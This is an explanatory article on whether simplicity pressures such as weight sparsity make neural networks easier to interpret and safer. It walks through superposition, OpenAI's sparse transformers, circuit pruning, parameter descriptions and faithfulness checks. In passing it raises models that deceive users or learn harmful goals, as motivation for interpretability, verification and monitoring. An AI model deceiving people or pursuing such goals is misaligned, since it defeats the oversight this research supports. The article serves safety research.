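# Does training AI models to be simple inside make them safer, or only easier to read?

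## What does it mean for a model to be simple inside, and how could that make it safer?

A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so nobody writes down the steps by which it reaches an answer. Interpretability research tries to recover those steps. Most interpretability researchers start from a finished network and work backwards. A smaller group changes the training so that the network has fewer connections, fewer active parts or more clearly separated modules, hoping that people can then follow its computation. A *simplicity pressure* is any penalty, constraint or design choice in training that favours simpler internals. People argue that these pressures make models easier to read and that they make models safer, but evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

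### The parts of a transformer

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights. Large language models have billions of weights, and in an ordinary, or *dense*, model almost all of them are nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

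Current chatbots use an architecture called the transformer, which handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the original encoding plus the sum of everything that earlier components have written (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). This lets researchers ask how much a single component contributed to the total.

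Two kinds of component write to the stream. *Attention heads* move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how strongly to draw on each available token, takes a weighted average of what it reads from them, and writes that average back to the stream. These strengths change with every input, while the learned weights stay fixed after training. *MLP blocks* (multilayer perceptrons) work on one token at a time. A wide layer of neurons reads the stream, and another set of weights writes the neurons' output back. A *circuit* is a small set of connected parts that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it.

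### Three concepts in two neurons

A network would be much easier to read if each neuron responded to only one concept. Some neurons do, and researchers call them monosemantic. But many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in small networks they built for the purpose.

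Suppose a network has two neurons, whose values can be positive or negative, and must record three concepts: French, legal text and sarcasm. If the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement puts them at the corners of an equilateral triangle. French becomes the pair (1, 0), legal text (−0.5, 0.87) and sarcasm (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept back, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the two products.

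- With French alone, the neurons hold (1, 0). The readings are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, and the recovery is perfect.
- With French and legal text together, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87). Both concepts read 0.5, half their proper strength.
- With all three, the values cancel to (0, 0) and every concept is lost.

The second neuron goes positive for legal text and negative for sarcasm. The two are unrelated and share a neuron only because the model has too few to represent each feature separately. Someone who looked only at that neuron might wonder what they have in common.

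The scheme works because concepts rarely appear together. If each concept appears independently on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any concept contain more than one. The scheme also depends on the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues split the network's error into error from concepts it fails to store and error from interference between those it does store. In a purely linear network, storing two concepts without interference and dropping the third gives an error of 1 unit. The full-strength triangle gives an error of 1.5, since each of six ordered pairs of concepts contributes (−0.5)², or 0.25. With the ReLU, negative interference adds no error on inputs with a single concept, so the triangle's error on those inputs falls to zero.

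Elhage and colleagues conjectured from such results that an ordinary network is a noisy simulation of a much larger and sparser one. This conjecture is a large part of the motivation for simplicity pressures, because if it is right, perhaps one can train the larger, sparser network directly. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a conjecture for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also arise without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they appear even when a network has room for every concept, if it stores the concepts along directions rotated away from the neurons. For example, if two concepts are at right angles to each other and each is tilted 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons will respond to both concepts, so removing superposition would not by itself guarantee readable neurons.

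### Six things called simplicity

Researchers use "simple" for at least six properties of a network, and each leaves something complicated.

| Kind of simplicity | What is small | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weight sparsity | The number of nonzero weights, written L0 | Listing where those weights sit can take many bits |
| Activation sparsity | The number of neurons active on any one input | Almost every weight can be nonzero |
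| Attention sparsity | The number of other tokens from which each token draws information | Weights and neurons can stay dense |
| Modularity | The number of connections between groups of units | Each group can be a tangle inside |
| Small weight norm | The overall size of the weights, for instance the sum of their squares | No weight need be exactly zero |
| Short description length | The number of bits needed to specify the network | Many weights can be nonzero if they follow a pattern |

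A model can have one of the properties in the first two rows without the other. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many blocks of neurons, so only a small part of the model is active at once. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) classes them as weight-dense because nearly all their weights are nonzero.

Two kinds of simplicity, having few nonzero weights and having small squared weights, can conflict. Suppose a neuron has two inputs that always carry the same signal. Its output is the same whether it uses one input with a weight of 1 or both with weights of 0.5. Using one input is sparser, but the squared weights then sum to 1, compared with 0.5 when it uses both. Training that penalises squared weights therefore favours using both inputs.

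A sparser network can also take more bits to describe. If a network has 1 million weights and 1,000 of them are nonzero, specifying which 1,000 takes about 11,400 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 1,000 items from a million. A network with 100 million weights and the same number of nonzero ones is a hundred times sparser, but specifying their positions takes about 18,000 bits because there are more possible positions. The values of the nonzero weights take the same number of additional bits in both cases. Gao and colleagues note the same effect in their own models, where the bits needed to locate the nonzero weights grow roughly as L0 (the number of nonzero weights) times the logarithm of the total number of weights. They also found that enlarging a model at fixed L0 made its circuits smaller, so the network with the longer description may well be easier for people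 to read.

Weight size is a poor guide to description length for a different reason. A small number can have many digits. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) write each weight as a fraction. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 is 1117/50,000, which takes more bits. They observe that a single weight with enough digits could in principle encode an entire training corpus, and neither counting nonzero weights nor limiting their size would detect it.

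Abudy and colleagues tested this on tiny networks that already solved a task perfectly. One of these, for strings of properly matched parentheses, takes 113 bits to encode. They used a genetic algorithm to add, remove and alter its parts under different penalties. With a penalty on description length, the result still took 113 bits. With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, it grew to 753 bits, and its error on test strings rose to 7.5% above the theoretical minimum. With a penalty on the squares of the weights, it grew to 1,140 bits, and the error rose to 10.7% above the minimum. Developers don't train language models with genetic algorithms, but the size penalties also pushed networks away from perfect solutions under ordinary gradient-based training, in the three tasks where it was possible to run it.

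Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that small norm and short description nearly coincide for transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights at fixed precision. This precision sets a minimum size for nonzero weights, so a small norm requires most weights to be exactly zero, and the remaining weights carry information mainly through their positions. If the shortest program that computes a function is K bits long, the smallest possible norm of a transformer that computes it, in suitable units, approaches K divided by log₂K as K grows. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000.

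Part of the proof limits what the example of the two sparse networks shows. Neurons with no incoming connections compute nothing, so one can delete them and renumber the rest. If most of the larger network consists of such neurons, its extra bits disappear, but if each neuron keeps a few connections, there are none to delete. The theorem also covers only the best possible network for each function. Training may not find that network, and Musat has preliminary evidence that the match does not hold for the usual probability distributions over weights.

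### How training imposes simplicity

Training proceeds by small corrections. A loss function scores how wrong the model's predictions are, and gradient descent nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The most familiar way to favour simplicity is to add a penalty to that score. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) gives the general form:

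L(θ) = CE + λ · Reg(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, CE (cross-entropy) measures how badly the model predicts its training data, Reg measures complexity, and λ sets how much accuracy training gives up for simplicity. Training has to balance the two. When *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) dropped the accuracy term and minimised description length alone, it got a network with no hidden units and no connections.

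The choice of Reg determines which kind of simplicity training favours. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights. Its pull on a weight stays the same as the weight shrinks, so it drives many weights to zero. An L2 penalty adds up the squares, and its pull fades as the weight shrinks, which leaves many weights small but few at zero. Weight decay, a close relative of L2, is standard in modern training, so most models that people call dense were already trained under a mild pressure towards simplicity.

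L0 and description length are harder to use. Slightly changing a nonzero weight doesn't change the number of nonzero weights, so gradient descent gets no signal from L0. Description length jumps irregularly as the weights change, which is why Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. Penalties can also target the neurons' activity instead of the weights. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by adding an L1 penalty on activations, but the loss was higher.

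A hard constraint sets the exact number of nonzero weights, so there is no λ to tune. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step, and gradually tighten the limit until as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The remaining option is to choose an architecture that rules out complicated arrangements from the start. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack (2026) built a model about the size of GPT-2 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019) with a bottleneck at every layer. Each bottleneck has to represent the layer's contents with a few entries from a very large dictionary, which a formula fixes in advance. Another example is the bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear functions of its input and uses no other nonlinearity. It can have as many weights as an ordinary layer,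 but its algebra is simpler.

A model can have a readable part built in and still not rely on it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) requires the readable components to be part of the computation that produces the model's output, so that modifying them directly alters the output. Some designs add a side channel to recover lost performance. Information can then bypass the readable part, and an explanation that mentions only that part will be incomplete.

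### Three routes from simplicity to safety

If one of these methods makes a network simpler, the network could be safer because people can inspect it, because they can prove things about it, or because it has learned to behave differently.

One reason to inspect a model's insides is that behavioural tests can show that it has a dangerous capability but cannot show that it lacks one, as Barez and colleagues note. Elhage and colleagues argued that a complete list of the concepts inside a model would be a step towards claims of the form "no circuit of this type exists", and might expose problems that nobody had thought to test for. In a network without superposition whose concepts line up with its neurons, the list of neurons would be that list. OpenAI hopes that interpretability will give early warning of unsafe behaviour, though it says that its sparse models are far smaller than frontier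 models and that large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted. Even a correct explanation may not be enough to make a model safe, because researchers who have found the mechanism behind a behaviour cannot always control the behaviour by altering that mechanism.

Proof offers a stronger guarantee over a narrower range. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then used a solver to try to prove that no slight change to an image's pixels could cause a misclassification. For a network trained to resist such changes but not to be sparse, the solver succeeded on 19% of 100 images, with an hour allowed for each. After they added an L1 penalty and removed small weights, it succeeded on 89.13% of images within two minutes each, and ordinary accuracy fell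 only slightly, from 99.17% to 98.99%. Fewer nonzero weights mean fewer variables for the solver to handle. However, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that removing weights helped only in small networks, and only when around 90% of all weights were removed.

For larger models, the solver needs help from someone who understands the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied 151 one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Checking every input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and establishes the true accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that uses the broad structure of the network needs only 2²⁵ operations and guarantees 95.31%. One that relies more on the researchers' interpretation needs 2²¹ but guarantees only 70.2%. The guarantee weakens because parts of the network look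 like noise. A proof has to assume the worst about any part nobody can explain, and these worst cases compound from one component to the next. Training for simplicity ought to tighten the guarantees if it left less of the network unexplained, but Gross and colleagues did not train for that.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) applied the approach at GPT-2 scale by rebuilding the model to suit the proof. He removed its normalisation layers, gave it a form of attention that produces exact zeros, and replaced the attention heads in the relevant circuit with short symbolic programs. A solver then confirmed that a circuit with three connections chooses the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. The guarantee covers only those prompts and that altered model. On a closely related task with brackets, Somani got an exact match only by keeping all 144 attention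 heads. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) similarly reports that methods based on proof and verification still run on small models. These methods also need a precise statement of what to prove, which is available for choosing the matching quotation mark but not yet for not deceiving users.

Finally, simplicity pressure could change what the model learns. Many different networks usually fit the same training examples but give different outputs on new ones, and a preference for simpler networks affects which one training produces. Researchers have seen such effects on a small scale. In grokking, weight decay can lead a network that has already memorised its training data to a solution that also works on new data. In the parentheses experiment, the type of penalty determined whether a network kept the exact rule or drifted towards an approximation. Neither case involves anything dangerous,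 but the same effect could matter if a harmless goal and a harmful one both fitted the training data.

Inspection and proof can make a simple model safer only if someone carries them out. A sparse network that nobody examines is exactly as dangerous as a dense network with the same behaviour. Training for simplicity could also change what a model learns, which could make it safer or more dangerous even if nobody examines it. Whether simplicity favours good goals or bad ones is disputed, and the answer may depend on the kind of simplicity. An argument that short descriptions favour a certain goal does not carry over to a model whose training merely set most of its weights to zero.

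## Does setting most weights to zero make a model readable, and what does it cost?

The most literal way to simplify a network is to remove most of its connections. In a dense transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI describes an alternative with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. This makes it harder for one neuron to serve many purposes and for the model to spread one concept over many places. Most of the evidence on whether this makes models readable, and what its drawbacks are, comes from Gao and colleagues, who built these sparse models.

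### Training with a shrinking budget of weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called *channels*. They learned to predict the next token of Python code written by larger OpenAI models. About 10 billion tokens of this code were deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary code.

In each training step, the optimiser uses the model's error to update every weight, including those at zero. The program then keeps only the largest entries in each weight matrix, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix may keep two weights and holds 0.9, −0.3, 0 and 0. If an update changes these to 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and 0, the second weight is set to zero and the third takes its place. Training can therefore move connections as well as remove them.

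The network starts out dense, and the limit on nonzero weights tightens steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, until as few as 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that this gradual tightening helped substantially, though it means the early part of training uses a dense network. They keep at least four connections for each neuron, because a neuron with none contributes nothing. They also compared their rule with a smooth approximation to an L0 penalty, which gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

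Two other design choices affect how to interpret the results. The models combine extreme weight sparsity with mild activation sparsity, since at many points in the model only the largest quarter of the activations can be nonzero. A little activation sparsity improved the balance between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. The models also contain one dense component, a table of how often each token follows each other token. The table is easy to understand, and with it the sparse weights don't have to memorise those frequencies.

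### Circuit size as a measure of readability

To test whether the models had become easier to read, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks. In each, the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to end a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. In a third, a variable starts out as either a set or a string, and the model must later choose between `.add` and `+=`.

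For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it alone. They divided the model into *nodes*, which are single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node has a switch that, when off, freezes the node at its average value over the training data. A second round of training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes still on. An on/off switch gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead when it computes the corrections.

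The same switches apply to every prompt and every token, so the circuit can't change from one example to the next. A final search finds the number of nodes at which the loss on the task reaches 0.15. A model would get that loss by giving the right answer a probability of about 86% every time, while random guessing between two answers gives a loss of 0.69. The circuit's size is its number of *edges*, the nonzero weights that connect two surviving nodes. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its circuit sizes across the 20 tasks.

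By this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted its training data equally well. The gap stayed roughly the same whichever target loss the researchers set. When they instead froze only the nodes in the circuit and left everything else running, performance on the task fell severely, so the rest of the model could not easily do the task without those nodes.

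Counting edges does favour sparse models, however. If a circuit has 10 channels that feed 10 neurons, a dense model will have 100 edges between them, because nearly all its weights are nonzero. A sparse model might have 15 edges between the same number of channels and neurons. Someone who wants to explain the dense circuit completely has to account for all 100 edges, so the difference is real, but it doesn't show that the dense model uses 16 times as many neurons.

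Dense models can also have small circuits when size is measured by counting neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model from Meta, chooses verbs that agree with their subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"). About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. The circuits shrank by a factor of 100 when the researchers measured the activity of individual neurons instead of the output of the whole MLP block, which much earlier work had measured. A circuit's size therefore depends heavily on what researchers count, and finding a small set of neurons does not prove that special training was necessary. Weight sparsity is meant to simplify the connections among neurons, which a neuron count does not measure.

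The sparse models show a tradeoff between readability and capability. If the width of the model stays fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, which is the most encouraging result for scaling the method. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable, and they still reported this limit when they presented the work at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026.

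### How one model closes a string

A small circuit may still be impossible to understand, so the researchers also interpreted three circuits by hand. They picked ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The clearest, the circuit for closing strings, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

An attention head compares the current token's *query* with each token's *key* to determine how much of that token's *value* to read. Heads in dense models use many channels for each of these, but the head in this circuit needs one channel for the query and key and another for the value.

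1. The model reads an opening quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects quotation marks in general. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
3. At the point where the string has to end, the query is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the token with a large key, the opening quotation mark, and ignores the text in between.
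4. The head copies that token's value to the current position. A positive number makes the model predict a double quotation mark, and a negative number makes it predict a single one.

Gao and colleagues tested parts of this account outside the task, on ordinary training data. Replacing the query with a true constant did less than a fifth of the damage that deleting it did, so treating the query as constant is a fair approximation. The head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this node because it was unusually clean, and other nodes in the circuits respond to more than one thing.

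The neurons and attention channels in the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. With so few, a person could perhaps have found the circuit just by following connections, without starting from a task. If this worked in general, researchers could look for mechanisms they had not thought to test for. This approach is less promising for the other two circuits. The one that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string passes through two attention heads, whose relevant channels have 100 connections to the rest of the model. The first head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the name comes up again, the second head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers consider this explanation partial.

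### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

The bracket-counting circuit provided a stronger test because it implied that the model would make particular mistakes. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Its circuit estimates nesting depth from an average, whereas a sensible program would add one for each opening bracket and subtract one for each closing bracket. One attention head attends almost equally to every token so far, averages a signal that is high on opening brackets, and writes the result to a single channel as the depth estimate. A second head acts as a threshold, so the model outputs two closing brackets only if the estimate is high enough.

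Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes it with two brackets. A flat list with 1 opening bracket among 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, and the model correctly uses one. But the average can go wrong in either direction:

- If someone puts a stray opening bracket in a comment before the flat list, there may be 2 brackets among 12 tokens. The average rises to about 0.17, and the model should now use one closing bracket too many.
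- If the nested list is long, with 2 opening brackets among 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05. The model should now use one closing bracket too few.

The numbers here are illustrative, but Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. In the full model, the error on long lists followed the strength of the depth channel exactly, so removing the rest of the network had not caused the failure. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. By reading a sparse model, the researchers had found a flaw in ordinary ones, though the dense models may not contain the same circuit, since any method that averages over the text would have this problem.

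This kind of evidence is better than a count of edges, because a wrong explanation could easily be small but would be less likely to predict two surprising errors. Even so, the bracket circuit is less tidy than its diagram. The simplified version has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model. To produce it, the researchers removed by hand some parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. They also call freezing nodes at their averages an imperfect test of whether a circuit matches the model's own computation.

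Circuits are also harder to describe when the strength of a signal carries information. The depth channel has different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so calling it a bracket detector would be incomplete. To see how common this is, the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. Many circuits still worked, though the results were noisy. Having more nonzero weights generally helped, even though it had made circuits larger. A sparser model can therefore have smaller circuits whose parts are harder to describe as simply on or off.

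### How many individual weights can be described?

Circuits explain only the behaviours researchers choose to study, and a connection that helps to close strings may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a person could describe the role of a single weight across all the text the model processes. They sampled weights from the MLP blocks of four models and used a language model to automate the work.

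For each weight, their program runs the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with that weight set to zero. It collects the places where the predictions changed most and shows them to the language model with a few words of context. The language model then writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the best guess was that it matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

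The program then tests each guess by switching the weight off everywhere except where it should matter according to the guess. If the guess is right, this should restore nearly all the performance lost by deleting the weight, and switching the weight on only in the other places should restore almost nothing. To pass, a guess must recover at least 75% of the loss in the first test and at most 25% in the second. It must also cover no more than half of the text, because a function that always returned "true" would pass both tests without describing anything. The guess about "import" and "from" scored 100% and 0%.

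The winning guess could still reflect chance patterns in the text it came from, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored it again on ten separate samples of new text. They called a weight *robustly* interpretable only if its average score was reliably high across all ten. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed each version of the test.

| Model | Same text | One sample of new text | Robust |
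|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the dense ones. The stricter test lowered every figure, but the dense models' fell proportionally more. On Pythia, the choice of text accounted for about half of the variation in scores between weights. On the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation reflected lasting differences between the weights.

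The two models trained on simple stories are the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. OpenAI's model and Pythia differ in many ways besides sparsity. Part of the gap may also come from the size of each weight's effect. A sparse model has few nonzero weights, so deleting one often has a clear effect, and about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the robust test. The dense models had hardly any weights with large effects. A weight whose removal changes almost nothing is hard to describe in any model, and a dense model might still be readable in units larger than a weight.

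Some of the descriptions reveal more than a label for the whole neuron would. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The program found separate roles for these weights, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Another weight, in the circuit that closes strings, was described much better by functions that could look at earlier tokens, because whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string depends on what came before it. The best score rose from −0.98 with only the current token to 0.83 when the functions could also look back up to eight tokens, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

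Even in the best model, 85% of the sampled nonzero weights had no robust description. Some may have roles that short Python functions can't easily express, such as responding to words that refer to a person. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though it never changed the order of the four models. A successful description specifies only when a weight matters, not what the weight contributes at those moments or how thousands of such contributions combine into behaviour.

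### Why sparse models cost so much

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar capability, even though most of its weights are zero and multiplying by them doesn't affect the result. For example, a matrix with 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns has about 16.8 million entries. If 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, only about 16,800 multiplications affect the result.

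Current chips can't take much advantage of the zeros. The fastest circuits on a graphics processor multiply dense rectangular blocks of numbers, which they fetch from memory in regular pieces. When the nonzero weights are scattered through the matrix, nearly every block contains a few of them, so the processor has to fetch and multiply the zeros too. Its general-purpose circuits can pick out the nonzero weights, but on Nvidia's H100 they perform only about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with about 989 trillion for the dense circuits. Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose circuits were faster overall only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

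Nvidia's chips also support a regular kind of sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This can at most double the speed, and the gain was smaller in OpenAI's tests. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) designed a storage format and software for irregular sparsity in MLP blocks. They wanted to make language models cheaper, and did not claim that this would make them easier to understand.

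Better software for running sparse models would not remove the computational burden of training them. A weight set to zero may become nonzero later in training, so the training method computes an update for every weight, and the optimiser keeps running averages for all of them. Attempts to discard most of those averages made the models worse. Many neurons also stop activating during training, which wastes the computation spent on them. Gao and colleagues think there is considerable room for improvement, but even purpose-built chips, in their view, could not make irregular sparsity as efficient as dense multiplication, because the wiring needed to connect any weight to any arithmetic unit takes up chip space.

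Gao and colleagues therefore do not expect anyone to train frontier models this way. When they announced the work, they said their main hope was to build one fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to learn from it how such models work in general. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked in reply how the method would extend to larger circuits, since the parts of a model that represent its high-level goals and principles would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that complex behaviours would produce enormous circuits, which people might need automated tools to understand. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

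### Using sparsity to explain dense models

If people use dense models, a sparse model would be more valuable if it helped explain a particular dense one. To try this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model of the same depth. Before every attention and MLP block, they placed a *bridge*, a pair of learned translations that convert the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's output when one model processes the text up to some block, a bridge translates the result, and the other model finishes the prediction.

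They reported two demonstrations, both on a dense model with four layers. The first used a channel in the sparse model that recorded whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. They gave the models a string that opened with a double mark, computed the change that would give this channel its value for a single mark, and applied that change to the dense model through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The second used a channel that recorded whether a line of code began with a word such as "if" or "while" and so needed a colon at the end. The researchers gave the models the line "return True" and shifted this channel towards its value for "while True". The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first demonstration.

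These results show that the sparse model's channels correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the two models compute it in the same way. Training rewarded the bridges for making the models interchangeable, and two programs can exchange intermediate results even if they compute those results differently. The researchers propose applying bridges to narrow but important subjects such as deception, which would take less work than explaining a whole model.

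In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a more efficient way to start from a dense model that doesn't require training a second network. They replace each weight matrix with a product of two sparse matrices that closely approximates it. This creates a new layer of units between the two matrices, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A researcher can then switch those units on and off to look for circuits, as with the nodes of a sparse model.

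They applied this to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights. The accumulated approximation errors gave a loss of 3.90, but adjusting the remaining weights on a little more text lowered it to 3.44. They also used OpenAI's method to train a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. It reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens, while the decomposition used 20.6 million, less than 1% as many. That figure excludes GPT-2's original training, which is fair if the aim is to understand an existing model. The two approaches gave circuits of similar quality on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit hurt the decomposed model's performance, but it barely hurt the model trained from scratch, or even improved its performance.

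Only about 68% of the weights were zero in this comparison, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models. There is also little evidence that people can understand the new units. Yan and colleagues examined six from a circuit for comparing numbers. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. The researchers warn against assuming that each unit acts alone or represents one concept. They have decomposed single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, but not a complete model of that size.

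Others have used OpenAI's rule but left more weights nonzero. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with 416 million weights to choose the next step of short logical proofs, with between 25% and 90% of the weights set to zero. At 75%, which leaves roughly 104 million nonzero weights, the models still did well on the basic version of the task. But their circuits shared few connections with circuits from dense models trained on the same proofs, sometimes hardly more than chance would produce. The attention heads seemed to overlap much more, until the researchers broke ties between equally important heads at random. If sparse and dense models solve the same problem through different connections, a sparse model trained separately may be a poor guide to how a dense one works. Some of the mismatch could also come from differences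 in how circuits are extracted and compared.

None of this work has produced a large model that is both very sparse and readable. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe getting past tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge, and say that sparse training takes substantially more compute than ordinary training.

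## Are the small circuits what the model really computes?

If a circuit gives the right answers by itself, the model contains parts that can do the task, but the model may actually do the task in another way. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches the model's computation, not just its output.

Researchers usually check whether a circuit is what the model really computes with two tests, which Yan and colleagues call sufficiency and necessity. A circuit is sufficient if the model still performs well with everything else switched off, and necessary if performance drops when only the circuit is switched off. Circuits in OpenAI's sparse models did well on both tests. According to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), earlier researchers also required minimality (the circuit has no unnecessary parts) and completeness (it includes everything the model uses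 for the task). Searching for the smallest circuit favors minimality and may make the circuit less complete.

### What a search for small circuits can exploit

OpenAI's pruning method rewards a circuit for low loss and few nodes, but not for working the way the full model does. The search is also powerful. Gao and colleagues used 256 pruning runs to tune the settings for each combination of model and task, which improved the results dramatically. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, and some of those choices may do a task by coincidence. Earlier studies used similar methods to get good performance on vision tasks from networks with random weights. Because those networks had learned nothing, the ability must have come from the search.

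The effects of removing different parts can also cancel out. Suppose a model chooses between "he" and "she" by adding up scores, and a positive total means "he". On some prompt the total is 1. Freezing node P at its average would lower the total by 5, and freezing node Q would raise it by 5. If pruning freezes both, the total is still 1, and the circuit seems to work without them. But freezing P alone would bring the total to −4 and change the answer to "she", so the circuit leaves out a node that affects the model's answer.

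### Small circuits for a nonsense task

In 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated OpenAI's work on models trained on short English stories. The model had three tasks. The first was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". The second was to continue a sentence with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", with the pronoun for the first person named. The third was to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

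OpenAI's main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but the researcher found several ways in which they were not faithful to what the model computes.

One check used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the method distinguishes the two tasks to some degree. But a 30-node circuit is still small enough that someone could have drawn it, labelled its parts and presented it as a discovery.

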